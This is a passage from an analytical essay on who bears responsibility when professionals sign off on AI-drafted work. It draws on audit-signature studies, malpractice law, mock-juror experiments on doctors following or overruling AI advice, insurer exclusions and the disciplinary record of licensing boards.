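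A pharmacist has to question a doctor's prescription even though she took no part in the decision. Before dispensing a drug, she checks the dose and possible interactions with the patient's other medicines. Somebody must also confirm that the right tablets are in the bottle. For opioids and other controlled drugs, federal rules give the pharmacist a responsibility corresponding to the prescriber's, so the doctor's signature does not protect her if she knowingly fills an improper prescription.

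Pharmacy boards have already had to decide when a machine can do part of a pharmacist's work. Some states let trained technicians check the contents of the bottle. Texas lets a machine do that check if a pharmacist has verified the packaged stock that goes into it and has reviewed each new prescription. The machine is easy to test because matching a barcode to a label has a definite right answer. Texas leaves it to the pharmacist to decide whether a drug suits a frail patient with bad kidneys, a question that often has no definite answer.

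Engineering boards want a signer who took part in the work and knows the reasons for the design, while pharmacy law relies on a pharmacist who didn't write the prescription and has no stake in defending it. AI drafting puts most signers in the pharmacist's position, regardless of their profession's rules. But a pharmacist usually has an independent record of the patient's other medications. A signer who sees only the draft and the software's explanation has nothing independent to check the draft against.

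### Whether signing by name improves audits

Some of the best evidence on signatures comes from auditing, because several countries began requiring the partner's own name at known dates. In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge has had to sign personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits from just before and after the change, and British companies with similar American and European ones.

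Audit quality is hard to observe, so researchers use indirect signs. One is abnormal accruals, which are unusually large parts of reported profit that rest on accounting estimates instead of cash. They may mean that managers have manipulated the figures. Carcello and Li found that abnormal accruals fell after the change and that fewer companies only just reached an earnings target. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they object to something in the accounts. Audit fees rose significantly. In *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, Liu (2017) found that British financial analysts had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

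The timing weakens both results. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, point out that the financial crisis struck in 2008 and that other requirements of the same British companies law were coming into force. Foreign companies are a reasonable control for the crisis if it hit them equally hard, but not for the other British reforms.

The Netherlands required partners to sign audit reports before Britain did. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits under the rule with earlier Dutch audits and with British audits from before Britain's rule. They detected no substantial change in audit quality, and their calculations suggest they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

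In the United States, the PCAOB raised the idea of a personal signature in 2009, arguing that signing would itself make partners feel more accountable. The large accounting firms replied that partners were already careful and that greater legal liability would only make audits more expensive. Under the compromise that took effect in January 2017, the partner still signs the firm's name, and the firm discloses the partner's name in a separate form up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing.

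Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also found that several measures of quality rose from one year to the next. They then added control groups to test whether the rule was responsible. One was companies whose websites already identified the partner in recordings or transcripts of shareholder meetings, so the new form revealed little. Another was companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect.

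With these comparisons, eight of the nine measures showed no significant effect. Companies did recognise bad news in their accounts sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named the partner, but not relative to the other group. A modest benefit is still possible, because the team could rule out only effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much companies normally differ from one another.

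Naming auditors may also have made them more cautious without making them more accurate. A going-concern warning tells investors that a company may not survive the coming year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors issued more of these warnings under the American rule, and that more of them were false alarms. A false alarm can hasten a company's bankruptcy, because banks may refuse to lend to it. A doctor might similarly protect herself by refusing to renew prescriptions that are safe.

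One explanation for the weak American results is that partners there already had so much to lose that a name on a form added nothing. Bédard and colleagues examined this explanation in Canada, where regulation is less strict. Over ten years, different groups of Canadian auditors had to put a permit number in the report, name the partner in the American form, or name the partner in the report itself. Only three of 32 results were statistically significant, all toward better audits. Chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. The permit number made no widespread difference in the long run either.

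Together, the studies suggest that naming the partner has little effect on most audits. The British results are more encouraging, but they come from the setting where the most other things were changing at the same time.

### Executives who certify the accounts

Chief executives are closer to the signer of an AI draft, because they sign accounts that other people compiled. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each report personally. According to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), they declare that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that the company has controls good enough to support that belief, and that they have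 evaluated those controls. Under Section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Investors may have learned little from the signatures. Yeager (2007) reports in *FSU researcher* that Bruce Haslem and two other economists found no change in share prices when executives certified their accounts. Haslem concluded that investors had already worked out which companies to trust. Griffin and Lont, however, did find an effect. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *SOX after Ten Years* and judged that the two studies' methods differ too much to reconcile their results. Share prices are also a poor test of care, because investors have no reason to pay more for shares when an executive spends an extra week checking accounts that were already honest.

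Other researchers looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts themselves. When a company only just meets analysts' forecasts, its managers may have adjusted an estimate to get there. Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that just meeting forecasts became less common in the second, third and fourth quarters after the certification rules took effect. But the same act created a new audit regulator and tightened the rules for boards, and executives had just seen the consequences of the Enron scandal. A comparison of before and after can't separate the effect of certification from these other causes.

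A study from India has a better comparison, because the country's Companies Act of 2013 made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. In *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, Shette and Kuntluru (2025) examined the second digit of profits reported by 4,128 companies for two years before and after the act. A manager with a profit of 198 million rupees may be tempted to report 200 million, and if many managers do this, the second digit is a zero too often and a nine too rarely. Before the act, annual profits showed this pattern clearly. Afterwards the pattern was no longer statistically significant in annual profits, while quarterly profits showed no improvement.

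One would expect this if certification made executives more careful. But the act also changed other rules for annual accounts, and a deviation can lose statistical significance without shrinking much. The result is suggestive, and it comes from a country with weak enforcement, where a new personal duty could plausibly matter more than it does in the United States.

Coates and Srinivasan concluded that American financial reporting probably improved after 2002, but that research on the cause was weak. The more convincing studies they reviewed concern a different part of the act, Section 404, which requires companies to report on their internal controls and auditors to examine them. Congress and the regulators phased this in by company size, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below a $75 million threshold. Those above it reported their profits more conservatively. Section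 404 required someone to inspect the process that produced the accounts, which is much more than signing them.

An executive's signature also carries less legal risk than the prison terms suggest. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn describes the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the act, as reluctant to pursue violations of Section 302.

### The retracted study of signing at the top

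A well-known 2012 psychology paper seemed to offer much stronger evidence that signatures affect behaviour. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. The paper contained two laboratory experiments and a field experiment in which car insurance customers reported how far they had driven. Several government agencies moved the signature on their forms as a result.

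*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that the finding could not be reproduced. The five original researchers and two others found no effect in five new experiments with 4,559 participants. They also found none in a preregistered repetition of the first laboratory experiment, with a larger sample than the original.

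In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists who scrutinise published research, presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the field experiment, which covered 13,488 insurance policies. The distances were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, a pattern real driving would never produce. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar on the website Many Co-Authors.

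The paper therefore provides no evidence that signing makes people honest. The failed replications don't show that signatures are useless either, since they mainly tested where on the form people signed. Even a sound result would have little bearing on professional sign-offs. A driver who reports his mileage knows the truth and decides whether to tell it, but a doctor who approves a draft prescription renewal may be honest and still miss a dangerous drug interaction.

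### When the signer did not do the work

A signature has legal effects whether or not it changes how the signer thinks. It records in advance who approved a draft, so an injured patient doesn't have to work out afterwards whether the clinic, the software company or the doctor made the decision. Under rules like Rule 11, the signer also can't use the excuse that someone else wrote the document. And because the draft has no force until she signs it, she can refuse to sign until it is changed, if her employer lets her.

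The audit studies compared partners who signed under their firm's name with partners whose own names were public. All of them already held licences and faced possible sanctions, so the studies do not measure the value of licensing or the threat of sanctions. None of the studies tested removing the partner altogether, which would be a far bigger change. They do suggest that making names more prominent adds little where responsible people are already in place. A legislature that wants doctors to review AI drafts more carefully should not expect much from making them type their full names instead of clicking a button.

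A signer with a great deal to lose may also miss a problem, because fear of a lawsuit does not give her information she lacks. Coates and Srinivasan recount that Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean audit report on 28 January 2008, less than seven weeks before the bank failed. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, did better than auditors at spotting the weak banks in advance. However, an audit opinion is not a forecast, and some researchers blame the narrow scope of such reports instead of the auditors' judgement.

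A signature matters less than what the professional had to do before signing and whether anyone can verify that she did it. North Carolina's engineers must keep records of how they validated an AI tool's output, and a board can read those records after a bridge cracks. A doctor's click records a time and a name. If someone checks the time and finds that the click came three seconds after the draft appeared, that may indicate that the doctor didn't read the draft carefully.

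Professionals could also sign for the software itself. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a new licensed profession, the "AI architect", whose members would have to approve certain AI systems during development and before use. Like a company's in-house lawyer, an architect would owe duties to the public that rank above her employer's wishes. She would carry insurance and could lose her licence, but the law would protect her from dismissal for refusing to sign.

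This would restore some of what responsible charge requires, because the architect would take part while the system was being built. The protection against dismissal would also give her more power to refuse than many doctors have when they approve drafts. But it is only a proposal, and a company could get round it by hiring architects who seldom object. An architect also could not replace the doctor who approves the individual prescription. She can test the software on thousands of old cases, but she will never see the latest blood test of the man who needs his tablets renewed, which his doctor can find in his file.

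## Who pays when AI-assisted professional work goes wrong

Suppose software drafts a renewal of the man's blood pressure tablets, and the doctor approves it without opening last week's blood test, which shows that his kidneys are failing and his potassium is dangerously high. Some common blood pressure drugs raise potassium further. A week later his heart stops. An ambulance crew revives him, but he can't work again. He can sue her for malpractice, and the prospect of a lawsuit like his is one of the main reasons to expect her to read the next patient's test. How strong that reason is depends on how likely he is to sue, what he must prove and who would pay him.

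### From injury to lawsuit

Before he can sue, he has to suspect that someone made a mistake. He was already ill, the hospital may tell him only that his kidneys failed, and nothing on the bottle shows that software drafted the prescription. He also needs a lawyer. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third, and pay the medical experts up front, so they turn down cases likely to win only a small award. Many states also require an expert to certify that the claim has merit, and every state sets a deadline for filing, commonly two or three years.

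Most patients injured by negligent care never file a malpractice claim. Harvard researchers reviewed about 30,000 records from New York hospitals for 1984 and searched for malpractice claims by the same patients. Russell Localio and colleagues reported in 1991 that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients, and that eight of those had filed a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the share who filed was below 2%. David Studdert and colleagues repeated the study for Utah and Colorado with records from 1992 and found that 97% of negligently injured patients had not sued.

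Both studies are old and cover only hospital patients. Software may raise the rate of claims, because it can record what it showed the doctor and when, and patients can now ask a chatbot to review their files. But even if the rate rose from 2% to 10%, nine in ten negligent injuries would still not lead to a claim.

The claims that patients do bring often concern sound care. In Utah and Colorado, reviewers found no negligent injury behind 14 of the 18 claims they could match to records. Insurers and juries then separate valid claims from invalid ones fairly well. In a 2006 study of 1,452 closed claims, Studdert and others found that patients received money in 73% of claims involving an injury from an error, compared with 28% of those involving no error. The bigger weakness is that most negligence never leads to a claim.

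The risk of a claim gives a doctor who approves drafts in bulk little incentive to review the blood tests. Suppose she approves 50,000 drafts a year and seriously injures one patient a year because she doesn't review the tests. If 2% of such injuries lead to a claim, she can expect one claim in 50 years. Spending 30 seconds on each test would take her more than 400 hours a year.

Doctors worry about lawsuits, perhaps more than they need to. Anupam Jena and colleagues calculated in 2011 that 7.4% of American doctors faced a claim in an average year and 1.6% had one that led to a payment. In the New York project, doctors put their chance of being sued at about three times the true figure. This fear changes how they work, though not necessarily for the better. In American military hospitals, active-duty soldiers could not sue for malpractice, but family members treated there could. Michael Frakes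 and Jonathan Gruber found that hospital care cost about 5% less for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

Doctors who do the work themselves seem to respond to the threat of a lawsuit by ordering more tests and treatment. The threat may matter more to the quality of a doctor's work when she approves a machine's drafts, because approving them carelessly saves her a lot of time.

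### What counts as careless

To win, the man must prove a breach, meaning that the doctor's work fell below the standard of care. Courts traditionally judged this by what doctors ordinarily do. Some American states now use the standard of what a reasonable doctor would do, which allows a jury to find a common practice careless.

If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system, a court will probably treat the system as a tool and ask whether a reasonable doctor would have relied on it. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision, as they would if she had misread a test. This is easy to apply to the blood pressure case, because the result was in the file and a competent doctor would have opened it. It is harder to apply if the laboratory never sent the result, because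 the doctor then had no way to see the error and a jury could reasonably find that she wasn't careless. The patient would then get no compensation from her, even though his injury would be just as bad.

Now suppose the software warns her to stop the drug and she renews it anyway. If most doctors would also have renewed it, custom ought to protect her. But the man's lawyer can show the jury a timestamped warning, and she has to explain why she overrode it.

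A doctor who never uses AI is fairly safe from liability as long as most of her colleagues don't use it either. But courts occasionally hold doctors liable even when they followed common practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state held two eye doctors liable for not testing a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The judges reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless and could have prevented her loss of sight. Other courts have seldom followed the decision, but its reasoning also applies to an accurate AI check that costs a few cents.

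Custom is also changing. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 81% of American doctors now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, according to the American Medical Association (AMA). This doesn't yet make any particular tool customary. The average doctor in the survey had 2.3 uses for AI, and using it to write up notes has no bearing on whether she should also use it to check for drug interactions. But once most doctors use AI to check for interactions, a doctor who doesn't will have trouble finding an expert to defend her.

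In a 2019 article, *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued that if a machine diagnoses a disease better than people do, malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use it. Hospitals will then have little reason to pay for a human opinion that is usually worse, and doctors who overrule the machine will take a legal risk. They proposed changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. Without such a change, liability meant to make doctors careful could give hospitals a reason to exclude them from diagnosis.

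### What mock jurors decided

Courts have still decided few cases on medical AI, so researchers have tested how potential jurors would decide. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen had warned that malpractice law favours standard care, so doctors would take a legal risk by following unusual AI advice even when it was good. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this warning with about 2,000 American adults in March 2020.

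Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the woman in every version. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

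Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German doctors because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, whereas American jurors choose between experts hired by the two sides. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning participants were less inclined to blame the doctor.

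| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The legal scholars' warning did not hold up. A doctor who received unusual advice was no safer if she rejected it and gave the standard dose. In 2020 she was slightly worse off, and in the later samples the difference was too small to matter. The AI's disagreement also made the standard dose look less reasonable. In the first and last rows, the patient received that dose with the same result, but American participants in 2020 rated the decision 5.77 when the AI agreed with it and 4.55 when the AI did not.

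Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Americans may have become more willing to let doctors overrule AI, or the two samples may have differed. The researchers excluded almost half of the later American participants because they had not finished the survey or had failed attention checks. The German doctors all worked at four university hospitals, and may be more comfortable with AI tools than the experts courts appoint.

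Radiology comes closer to an ordinary sign-off, because the radiologist accepts or rejects a finding the software has already made. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That rose to about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, about 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI less harshly if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

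In the group's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in March 2026, 282 people read about another missed brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she had looked once before seeing the result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The experiment can't show whether the second look or the independent first look made the difference.

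The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same either way, but evidence of a careful process protected the radiologist. This gives radiologists a useful incentive to reach their own conclusion before seeing the software's answer, so that they have something to check it against. But reading the image twice takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

The experiments also reveal an incentive to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, explains in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a radiologist who disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong will have that used against her. When radiologists defer to the AI for this reason, patients undergo scans and biopsies they don't need. Jurors never see the cases in which a doctor rightly overruled the software, because those patients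 have no injury to sue over. A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore open the blood test and approve the draft unless she is very sure it is wrong.

The percentages in these studies are a poor forecast of any actual verdict, because participants read a short written summary, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. Most real claims settle without a jury, but jurors' attitudes still matter because lawyers set settlement amounts by guessing what a jury would do.

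### Proving the cause

The man must also prove that the doctor's carelessness caused his injury, usually by showing that he would probably not have been injured without it. He has a good case, because if she had opened the test result, she would have seen the potassium level and stopped the drug.

NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* explains that when nobody can see how a model reached its answer, an injured patient struggles to show that a defect produced the wrong output. He may also struggle to show that the doctor was unreasonable to accept that output. When software misses a rare cancer that most radiologists would also have missed, the patient can't show that a more careful human reading would have saved him, even if the radiologist barely glanced at the scan.

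A client who sues a lawyer over a brief full of invented precedents generally has to prove that a proper brief would have won the original case. Auditors are even better protected, because most people who lose money after a bad audit are not their clients. New York's highest court held in 1931 that a lender could not recover its losses from careless accountants with whom it had no contract. In 1990 Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result for investors who had relied on an audit when buying shares. An auditor who approves an AI system's work too quickly may therefore owe nothing to most of the people she harms.

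### Who ends up paying

If the man wins, the doctor will probably pay nothing. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so the man will sue the clinic too. Malpractice insurance will cover the clinic, the doctor or both. Kathryn Zeiler and colleagues examined Texas claims from 1990 to 2003 and found that doctors rarely paid anything out of their own pockets. Malpractice premiums depend mainly on specialty and location, so one careless approval has little effect on the doctor's premium.

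The claim will still take up her time and worry her, often for several years. An insurer that pays on a doctor's behalf must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there. But if the man drops her from the suit and settles with the clinic alone, the payment normally doesn't have to be reported. The clinic can also be liable for its own decisions, such as buying software without testing it or giving her eight seconds for each draft.

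People harmed by AI-assisted work can also sue the software company. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, in many cases even if it was careful. But American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and these rules don't apply to either.

A software company that sells to clinics can also invoke the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. Under the rule, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment. The software company can argue by analogy that telling doctors to check every draft was a sufficient warning. This argument works only if a doctor stands between the product and the patient, so the company has a legal reason to want the doctor's signature even if she catches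 no errors.

A company can also state in its contracts that the professional makes the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Some contracts also include an indemnification clause, which requires the customer to reimburse the seller for whatever the seller has to pay to injured people. A clinic that signs one may have to pay for a defect in software it can't inspect.

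American courts may be becoming less favorable to developers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies behind AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. Two rulings from May 2025 fit that view, though neither involved a licensed professional. A federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. That case settled before trial. A federal judge in California allowed older job applicants across the country to join a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers.

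The Workday case is closer to a professional sign-off, because the employers formally made the hiring decisions. The judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the decision to its software. A patient could try a similar argument against an AI company if a clinic approves the company's drafts in bulk.

A 2024 European Union directive classifies software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may also presume that the product was defective or that it caused the injury, if the injured person has shown that this is likely. A patient injured by a faulty AI draft will therefore have a better chance against the developer in the EU than in the United States, and less need to sue a doctor for negligence.

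### Insurers' exclusions

All of this assumes that insurance covers the loss, and some insurers are moving to exclude losses involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a customer's fall and usually exclude professional mistakes anyway. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025. It applies to almost any use of AI and was written for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It isn't clear how many malpractice insurers have adopted anything similar.

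If the clinic's policy had such an exclusion, the man might win his case and still collect little. The doctor's own savings would be at risk, giving her a much stronger reason to read the blood tests or refuse to use the software. A cheaper way for insurers to get doctors to read the tests would be to cover AI-assisted work only when the clinic can show that somebody reviewed it properly. Insurers already ask businesses to install sprinklers before insuring them against fire. They could ask clinics for records like those North Carolina requires of its engineers.

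### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for automated systems tends to fall on the wrong person. She argued that the human nearest to a system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this person's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

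One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered from it. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

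Some doctors expect the same treatment. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide, because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

Whether that is unfair depends on what the person could have done. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found serious faults in Uber's software and safety practices, but also found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. She had little control over the system, but she could have watched the road. The doctor who didn't open the blood test is in much the same position, unless she had too many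 drafts to approve that day, say 400, to check each one.

The crumple zone arguably also benefits the victim. The man knows from the signature which doctor approved the draft, and that doctor owes him a duty and usually has insurance. She or her insurer can try to recover a share from the developer, and can better afford to do so than a man who can no longer work.

This is a good argument for having a clear defendant, but that defendant doesn't have to be the doctor. If the law made the clinic pay whenever AI-assisted care fell below the standard, the man would have an even easier target. The clinic also chooses the software and decides how many drafts each doctor must approve, so it can prevent more errors than she can. New Zealand goes further. Since 1974, a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries, including many from medical treatment, without requiring them to prove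 fault. In return, they generally can't sue for compensation.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI that takes up much of Elish's complaint. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the system is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that responsibility under the brief would depend on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA also criticises indemnification clauses, according to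 Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Health systems and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance. One of the AMA's examples is an AI system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way of checking.

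The AMA represents doctors and, predictably, wants them to pay less. Other groups also take positions that match their interests. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems, while the device makers' trade association opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would cap some damages for companies in regulatory sandboxes, which are trials in which a state waives selected rules. The bill would also shield the physician whom an AI provider names as medical director.

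Still, matching liability to control is a sound principle, and it would improve on a contract that leaves all the liability with the doctor. If a clinic had to pay for errors that its doctors had no time to catch, it would have a reason to give them more time. But the principle also rewards a doctor for having little control. If she is responsible only for judgement she can meaningfully exercise, then having only eight seconds to review each draft is a defence, and she has less reason to object when the clinic cuts the time to five.

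A doctor's protection from liability would also depend heavily on how a legislature defined the intended use. If the developer's instructions tell doctors to check recent blood tests before approving a draft, a doctor who approves it without reading it has not used the product as intended and would get no protection. If the instructions say only that a doctor must approve each draft, she might be fully protected, and her patients would be relying on a reviewer who faced no liability for failing to read it.

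Some health systems already spare doctors from paying damages for negligence. In England, the National Health Service trust that employs a hospital doctor pays instead. Patients injured in American veterans' hospitals sue the federal government, because a statute bars them from suing the doctors personally. A doctor in either system can still lose her licence if the body that issued it finds her unfit to practise.

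## How licensing boards and courts punish bad work

Whether or not the man with the failing kidneys sues his doctor, he can report her to the state medical board. Filing a report is free and doesn't require a lawyer, but he won't receive any money, because the board decides only whether she may keep practising and on what terms. Unlike a court in a malpractice case, the board can discipline her for approving drafts without reading them even if no patient was harmed. Her insurance may pay for a lawyer to defend her before the board, but if the board suspends her, she must bear that penalty herself.

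### From complaint to sanction

Medical board staff first set aside complaints the board has no power over, such as billing disputes. For the rest, an investigator obtains the records and asks the doctor for her account, and another doctor often reviews the treatment. If the evidence supports a charge, the two sides usually settle. If they don't, there is a hearing, and the doctor can appeal to the courts if she loses. Lawyers go through a similar process, though in most states the highest court makes the final decision in serious cases.

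Most complaints about lawyers end before a formal investigation. In Massachusetts, the intake office handled 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% for investigation, according to *After the Complaint* by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Many of the others probably came from clients who had lost a case or did not understand what their lawyer was doing. In Washington State, sanctions rise from admonition through reprimand and suspension to disbarment, and even an admonition leaves a permanent public record, according to the state bar association's annual report (WSBA, 2025). A committee can instead send a private letter to a lawyer who only needs a caution.

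Lawyers are rarely disciplined. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports that American authorities publicly disciplined 2,872 lawyers in 2018, about 0.23% of those practising. The share was almost the same in Virginia, according to figures from the law firm Sands Anderson (2022). The state bar received 3,113 complaints in fiscal 2022 and publicly disciplined lawyers 71 times, including 19 licence revocations, most of them with the lawyer's consent.

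American Medical News (2006) counted 5,412 punitive board actions against doctors in 2005. The country had roughly 900,000 doctors then, so boards punished at most 0.6% of them. The malpractice research suggests that, in a given year, a doctor is more than twice as likely to have a claim paid on her behalf as to be punished by a board. Washington also licenses limited practice officers, who prepare documents for property sales. WSBA (2024) recorded seven complaints in 2023 about the state's 731 officers, so even if the authorities had upheld every complaint, they would have disciplined at most about 1% of the officers.

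Boards also depend on other people to tell them about bad work. According to the FSMB, the federation of American medical boards, some boards open an investigation when a doctor has a certain number of malpractice settlements within a set period. If patients start suing clinics and software companies instead of doctors, as the American Medical Association would like, these boards will lose one of their warning signs.

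### Boards made up of colleagues and competitors

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, observed licensing boards in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She found them strict with people who worked without a licence but lenient with licence holders, including doctors who had prescribed opioids recklessly or sexually abused patients. She told Marketplace that board members are experts in their profession but not in regulation (*AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, 2025).

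Much of her evidence comes from one state, and sitting in on meetings can't show how often boards let dangerous doctors off. Boards had answered similar criticism long before her book. Punitive actions against doctors rose by 35% between 2001 and 2005, and board leaders told American Medical News that they had cracked down on problem doctors, hired staff and handled complaints faster, though they acknowledged that there were also more doctors. Boards also have some real excuses. Many states require them to prove a charge to a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, and suspending the only doctor in a rural town leaves patients there without a doctor.

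Board members' sympathy for colleagues could become a bigger problem once AI writes the drafts. If the doctors on a board spend only a few seconds approving each AI draft in their own work, they are unlikely to call the same habit unprofessional in someone else.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a licensing board's harsh treatment of its members' competitors. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. When salons and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the whiteners and others to stop, and the whiteners did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the board had illegally suppressed competition. The board argued that antitrust law does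 not apply to a state agency.

The court rejected that defence by six votes to three. A board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if state officials actively supervise it. Those officials must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them.

Teladoc, which offers medical consultations by phone and video, used the ruling the same year to challenge a new Texas Medical Board rule that would have required many patients to see a doctor in person before getting a prescription. A federal judge blocked the rule, and Texas relaxed its law in 2017. An AI company that receives a letter from a board could try the same argument. But the ruling doesn't help a patient whose board is lenient with his doctor, because leniency doesn't shut out a competitor.

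### Whether stricter licensing improves the work

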